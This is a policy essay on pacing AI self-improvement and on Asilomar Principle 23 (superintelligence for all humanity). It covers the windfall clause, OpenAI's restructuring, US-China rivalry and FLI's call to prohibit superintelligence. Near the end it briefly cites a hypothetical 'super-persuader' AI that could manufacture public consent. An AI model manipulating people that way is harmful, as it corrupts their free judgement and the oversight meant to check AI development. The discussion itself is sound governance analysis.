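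Anthropic had already answered this kind of criticism in June. It argued that if one company stops, another takes the lead, and the world still has no process for deciding what to do. A rival could also cheat on an agreement, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Martin described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Both Anthropic and OpenAI might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint.

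Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses alone for a year. If the rival continues at the same speed, it catches up after three months and leads for the other nine, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by at most three months. The delay might be longer if the rival had been copying the leader's methods or racing because of the leader, and shorter if the rival were about to speed up anyway.

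In June, Willison (2026) reproduced a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard to restrain the leading laboratory without giving any other a lasting advantage. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for research on the most advanced AI, while everyone else could. Howard claimed that, by definition, the frontier would not advance, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to that rival, and the next laboratory could overtake it. The rule might slow progress, but it would not prevent self-improvement across the industry. Howard himself did not want a slowdown, and offered the rule as a test for companies that said they did.

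The critics are right that Anthropic can take some steps alone. It did so when it accepted outside evaluators, and Martin notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay that company's share sale. But a company can sincerely think the race is dangerous and also think that leaving it would make things worse. The second belief is convenient for the company, and each of its rivals can believe the same. To judge that belief in Anthropic's case, an outsider would need to know how far ahead Anthropic is and whether its rivals are less careful. Aguirre's proposal avoids this problem within one country, because a law would bind competitors too, but not between countries.

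### Doubts about a rapid explosion

The case for a limit is weaker if self-improvement will be slow. Fist and Khan found the evidence unclear in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Anthropic's own data suggested that its models had begun to improve faster, but an independent index by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Progress could stay at its current rate, they wrote, if computing power or data runs short, if research brings diminishing returns, or if the skills models learn in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, do not carry over to messier work.

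Some of the people giving the warning had similar doubts. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and Geoffrey Hinton were among those who published a white paper on the intelligence explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported their scenario, in which a year's advances take weeks. The group also thought an explosion far from certain, partly because training runs take time. They asked for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain AI work, since there would be little time to act once an explosion had begun.

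Anthropic itself cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that do not get faster limit the speed of the whole. Suppose that building a model takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times as fast. The job then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the job could never become more than five times as fast. Anthropic had already met one such limit when its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. The limit moves if AI learns to do the remaining work as well, which depends largely on whether models acquire the judgement they still lacked in June.

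Future of Life Institute staff cited a report by METR, an independent evaluator, as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI had nearly doubled the speed of AI development. That is a large effect, but a constant speedup is not yet the intelligence explosion Good described, in which each improvement speeds up the next.

Fist and Khan nevertheless wanted the US government to prepare, because a hurried response to a real acceleration might be worse than a planned one. They proposed thresholds for the research activities likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power to safety research or to practical uses of AI. People who expect no intelligence explosion could accept such a rule because they would not expect it to apply, much as sceptics at Asilomar could vote for Principle 22. Unlike Principle 22, the rule would require everyone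 to agree beforehand on a measurement that could prove them wrong.

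## Principle 23: superintelligence for all humanity

Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals", which he called the common good principle. Principle 23 keeps both conditions and the word "only", but puts the ideals first and adds that the benefit must go to humanity "rather than one state or organization".

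The words "rather than one state or organization" add little logically, because a benefit that only one state receives is not a benefit to all humanity. They are useful in practice because they name the two kinds of developer most likely to break the rule. They also make it harder for a country or company to use the excuse that whatever is good for it will be good for everyone in the end.

Bostrom spoke at the conference, so he probably had some influence, but there is little evidence of it. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *Joshua Greene Interview*, that Bostrom's book makes the same case for settling the matter early, but he did not say that the wording came from the book. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a statement written to show the effects of Bostrom's research, lists parliamentary reports and a TED talk but not the Asilomar principles.

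### Why everyone should share the gain

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) defended wide sharing without choosing a moral theory. It assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century and examined how this should shift the priorities of people with different values. For example, someone who cares little about economic equality today might have reason to care more about it if superintelligence arrives.

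In their argument from risk, Bostrom and colleagues use the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, its developers expose her to that danger whether or not she agrees, so fairness requires that she share in the benefits if things go well. She could not be compensated after a fatal catastrophe, so she has to be compensated in the outcomes where it doesn't happen. Bostrom and colleagues want her share to be commensurate with the risk, but they give no way to calculate it. A dollar per person would be an unfair share from a developer who had taken a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

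Sharing is also in people's interest, as long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence. An extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so most people would prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of owning everything. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. A 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives gives a person control of one life on average, but most people would rather be certain of controlling their own.

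Greene thought this was the main reason to adopt the principle in 2017, "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it". The argument has weakened since then, because a company that expects to win has less reason to insure itself against losing, and by 2026 a few companies were clearly ahead of the rest.

The third argument depends on how large the gains might be. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so rich that 5% of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would cost about $304 trillion a year, so world output would need to be about $6 quadrillion, or 75 times its 2017 level at market prices, which is a little more than six doublings. At the past century's pace of one doubling of output per person every 35 years or so, six doublings would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that once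 machines reach human-level intelligence, output could double every year or even every month.

In such a world, a small amount of generosity would achieve a great deal. A state that could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income would need to care only a little about others to do so. Bostrom and colleagues call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. They conclude that making sure powerful people have at least some generosity would matter more than making them more generous. The same reasoning applies to values as well as people. A planner who cared only slightly about animals might allow factory farming in a poor economy but ban it in a very rich one, where the ban would cost almost nothing.

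This works only for aims that money can satisfy and that people reject only because of the cost. It cannot settle a dispute in which one side wants what the other wants to prevent. Bostrom and colleagues also include more beneficiaries than Principle 23 does, adding animals and any digital minds that can suffer. A superintelligence that benefited all humans but mistreated every other sentient being would still meet the "all humanity" condition.

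### The windfall clause

In the 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that a company could honour the common good principle by promising to share only its profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned this suggestion into a draft policy, under which a company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they reached a level that no company has reached before. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, the interviewer presented the common good principle as the moral foundation and the clause as one way to carry it out.

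The payments depend on a company's annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the slice of profit within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues work through the case of a company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product:

| Slice of profit (share of gross world product) | Rate | Profit in this slice | Amount owed |
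|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 2% | 0.209% |

The company would owe 0.209% of gross world product, or about 10% of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, so Apple would have owed nothing.

A company might sign because the promise is cheap while success is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a company with a 1% chance of eventually owing $488 billion a year. After discounting for the odds and the long wait, they valued the promise at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might attract staff and face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation. Signing becomes more expensive as a company's prospects improve, so companies would need to be persuaded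 early. However, O'Keefe and colleagues were "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause.

The clause covers only part of Principle 23. It shares money after a company has earned it, which is closer to Principle 15 on shared prosperity, a principle O'Keefe and colleagues cite as evidence of support. It doesn't limit the purposes the superintelligence may serve. It would also miss gains that never appear as profit, such as a military advantage. And if a company earned more than 1% of the world's output and refused to pay, a court might struggle to force it to.

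### Shared ideals and shared benefits

Principle 23 requires superintelligence to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit all humanity, and a developer could meet either condition without the other. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, pays everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, and has the system enforce one religion's rules on marriage. The company has spread wealth widely, but its system serves ideals that billions of people reject. Another company might meet only the first condition by building a system that follows only ideals almost everyone accepts, such as the prohibition of torture, and keeping all the income for its owners.

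A harder case is an owner who follows shared ideals and shares the income, but keeps sole control of the system. This owner complies with Principle 23 on a literal reading, because the principle covers who benefits and does not mention control. Everyone else would still depend on the owner's goodwill, and a successor might have less of it. Principle 17 partly addresses this by requiring that the power gained by controlling advanced AI "respect and improve" the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends.

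Bostrom and colleagues don't settle whether control should be shared. They want individuals to keep guaranteed rights and a decent degree of power over their own lives. But they also say it might be better for one actor to gain a decisive advantage if nothing else could prevent a global catastrophe, such as the spread of a cheap weapon able to destroy humanity. Someone can therefore support sharing the benefits with everyone and still want very few people in charge.

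### Whose ideals, and who checks

Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that humanity does not agree on common values and that even the values people share change with time. He was commenting on Principle 10, which requires AI to align with human values, but his point applies at least as strongly to Principle 23, which makes shared ideals a condition of building superintelligence at all. Bartosch and colleagues, the German scientists, cited getting rich as an example of a widespread ideal, and wrote that a woman's right to an abortion and the protection of unborn life each have more than a billion supporters. They also asked why anyone should want to allow superintelligence in the first place.

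A defender can reply that "widely shared" does not mean unanimous. A short list of ideals, such as preventing famine and not killing people, would have very broad support, and a superintelligence could leave disputed questions to the people concerned. This answers the first half of Yampolskiy's objection better than the second. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a system built to serve their widely shared ideals might have preserved it. Bostrom and colleagues want rules and norms that can adapt, but someone would still have to decide which changes in values the system should follow.

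Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to who wrote the principles. Many of the invited participants had money or careers in AI. The public had no say in the agenda, though it could read the results. Blue and Hogan argue that a privileged and mostly white group claimed to know what would benefit all humanity, while prominent critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru were absent. They cite Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA and warned that scientists should agree on rules with the public early, because it will be too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. People who met in 2000 to review the 1975 model had also concluded that it needed a wider range of participants.

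Blue and Hogan put attendance at more than 1,000, although the published list has 156 names. The smaller figure strengthens their point.

A narrow group can still write a good rule, and Principle 23 goes against the apparent interests of many people at the conference, since it forbids them to build superintelligence for their own companies. But the principle needs interpretation, and the companies that build the systems will interpret it first. If they decide which ideals count as widely shared, Blue and Hogan's objection applies to every later decision as well as to the conference.

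Bill Hibbard, who had attended the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign the principles. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) objects that they require explanations only when AI causes harm or takes part in a court's decision. It argues that unless developers reveal what every advanced system is for and how it works, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and interpret them reasonably. Hibbard does not discuss Principle 23 by number, but the objection applies to it, because outsiders cannot tell whether a system serves humanity if its purpose is secret.

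Others had argued that openness would help criminals and make companies lose their lead. Hibbard answered that data matters more than algorithms, that governments could detect secret projects by their heavy use of computers and electricity, and that the stakes outweigh any loss of competitive advantage. Hibbard also quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or two, but that could be decisive in a race to superintelligence. A compromise is to reveal the methods to independent evaluators and the purpose to everyone. Anthropic took a step towards this in September 2026, when it promised outside evaluators ongoing access. The public would then have to trust the evaluators, but they do not profit from the system in the way its developer does.

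### OpenAI's promise to humanity

OpenAI made the best-known corporate commitment of this kind. Its 2018 charter says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a company that could raise money but limited investors' returns. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. This cap resembled a windfall clause with a rate of 100% above the threshold.

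In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

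The change may give the non-profit more money if OpenAI is merely very successful, because investors might never have reached their caps. If OpenAI earns an unprecedented fortune, the old structure would probably have given the non-profit more. Suppose the $10 million stake grows to $5 billion. Under the cap, $4 billion would have gone to the non-profit, but now the investor keeps it all. The warrant makes up some of the difference. Principle 23 matters most in this extreme case, so the restructuring moved OpenAI away from the principle's goal of sharing benefits.

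The non-profit's control is harder to assess. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions, one of which is that directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk had sued in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose, but in March 2025 a federal judge declined to block the restructuring in advance.

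The lawsuit could test what OpenAI owed to an early donor, a much narrower question than whether its technology benefits humanity. The attorneys general could bargain over the mission because they oversee charities in two American states. A farmer in Kenya is part of the humanity that OpenAI promised to benefit, but has no comparable way to enforce the promise.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

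The words "one state" are even harder to apply, because governments openly want to lead. Bartosch and colleagues pointed to Vladimir Putin's public claim that the first power to have strong AI would rule the world. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach artificial general intelligence first. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Later that month, the Chinese government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and described AI as a public good for all countries, while continuing to build up its own industry.

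None of this proves that either country has breached Principle 23. Like the AI companies, each government can sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if its own side wins the race. The principle provides no way to tell a sincere belief from a pretext, although a government could support its claim by promising in advance to share the benefits and letting others verify what it builds.

In theory, both countries have a reason to make that promise. If each has an even chance of winning and would be satisfied with half the gains, both do better by agreeing to share than by gambling. An agreement would also reduce the temptation to skip safety work, which Bostrom and colleagues name as one of the main dangers of a race. But the argument assumes that each side wants to be rich and secure. An equal division, however large the total, would not satisfy a government that wants above all to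 be stronger than its rival. The loser would also have to trust the winner to keep its word once it had superintelligence.

### From benefit to consent

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that goes well beyond its 2017 principles. FLI summarises it as a call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 106,000 people have signed the statement. In 2026 FLI also called for limits on self-improvement, a process that might lead to superintelligence.

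Principle 23 covers who will benefit from superintelligence, and the statement adds a requirement for public consent. The example of the girl in Azerbaijan shows the difference. Under the argument from risk, developers may expose her to danger if they give her a fair share of the gains. Under the statement, they may not go ahead until the public, which presumably includes her, strongly supports it. A generous, well-meaning company could satisfy Principle 23 by itself, but it would still need the public's consent to satisfy the statement. This requirement also partly answers Blue and Hogan's objection, because the decision would no longer belong to a group of invited experts.

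The conditions are vague, however. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or how to measure public support worldwide, including in countries without free elections. The Asilomar organisers, by contrast, could count votes and apply a 90% threshold. Supporters can answer that a short statement sets a direction and that governments would work out the details, but a government that wanted to lift the ban early could exploit the vagueness.

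Consent may be hard to obtain honestly as well. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a "super-persuader", an AI able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. If companies used one to campaign for superintelligence, a large majority in favour would mean little. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might need their own AI advisers before their consent could count. This is a reason to seek public agreement before super-persuaders exist.

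Another objection is that scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without building something close to it. The prohibition would still let them study weaker systems, and they could learn a great deal from these. But they might never reach a consensus, because controls that work on weaker systems may not work on a much stronger one. People who think the danger is extreme would accept that result, but those who expect superintelligence to cure diseases would not.

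If superintelligence would bring great advances in medicine, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care about their own survival, or their families', may want it soon enough to save them. About 60 million people die each year, so on the extreme assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death, a ten-year ban would lead to about 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of a population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the ban would still save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. With less optimistic assumptions about medicine, or any weight on future generations, a smaller reduction would be enough.

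A prohibition also has to bind countries that do not want it. Bartosch and colleagues list technologies that societies have given up, including biological and chemical weapons and the coolants that damaged the ozone layer. Societies usually gave them up only after the damage was visible and a clear majority refused to accept the danger. With superintelligence, waiting for visible damage could be fatal. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require an authority with intrusive powers of inspection, and if that authority later decided to build superintelligence, it could become the "one organization" that Principle 23 warns against.

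Consent also would not guarantee that everyone benefits. A large majority could strongly support a superintelligence that made most people richer at the expense of a small minority. If scientists also agreed that the system was safe, the project would meet both of the statement's conditions but still breach Principle 23.
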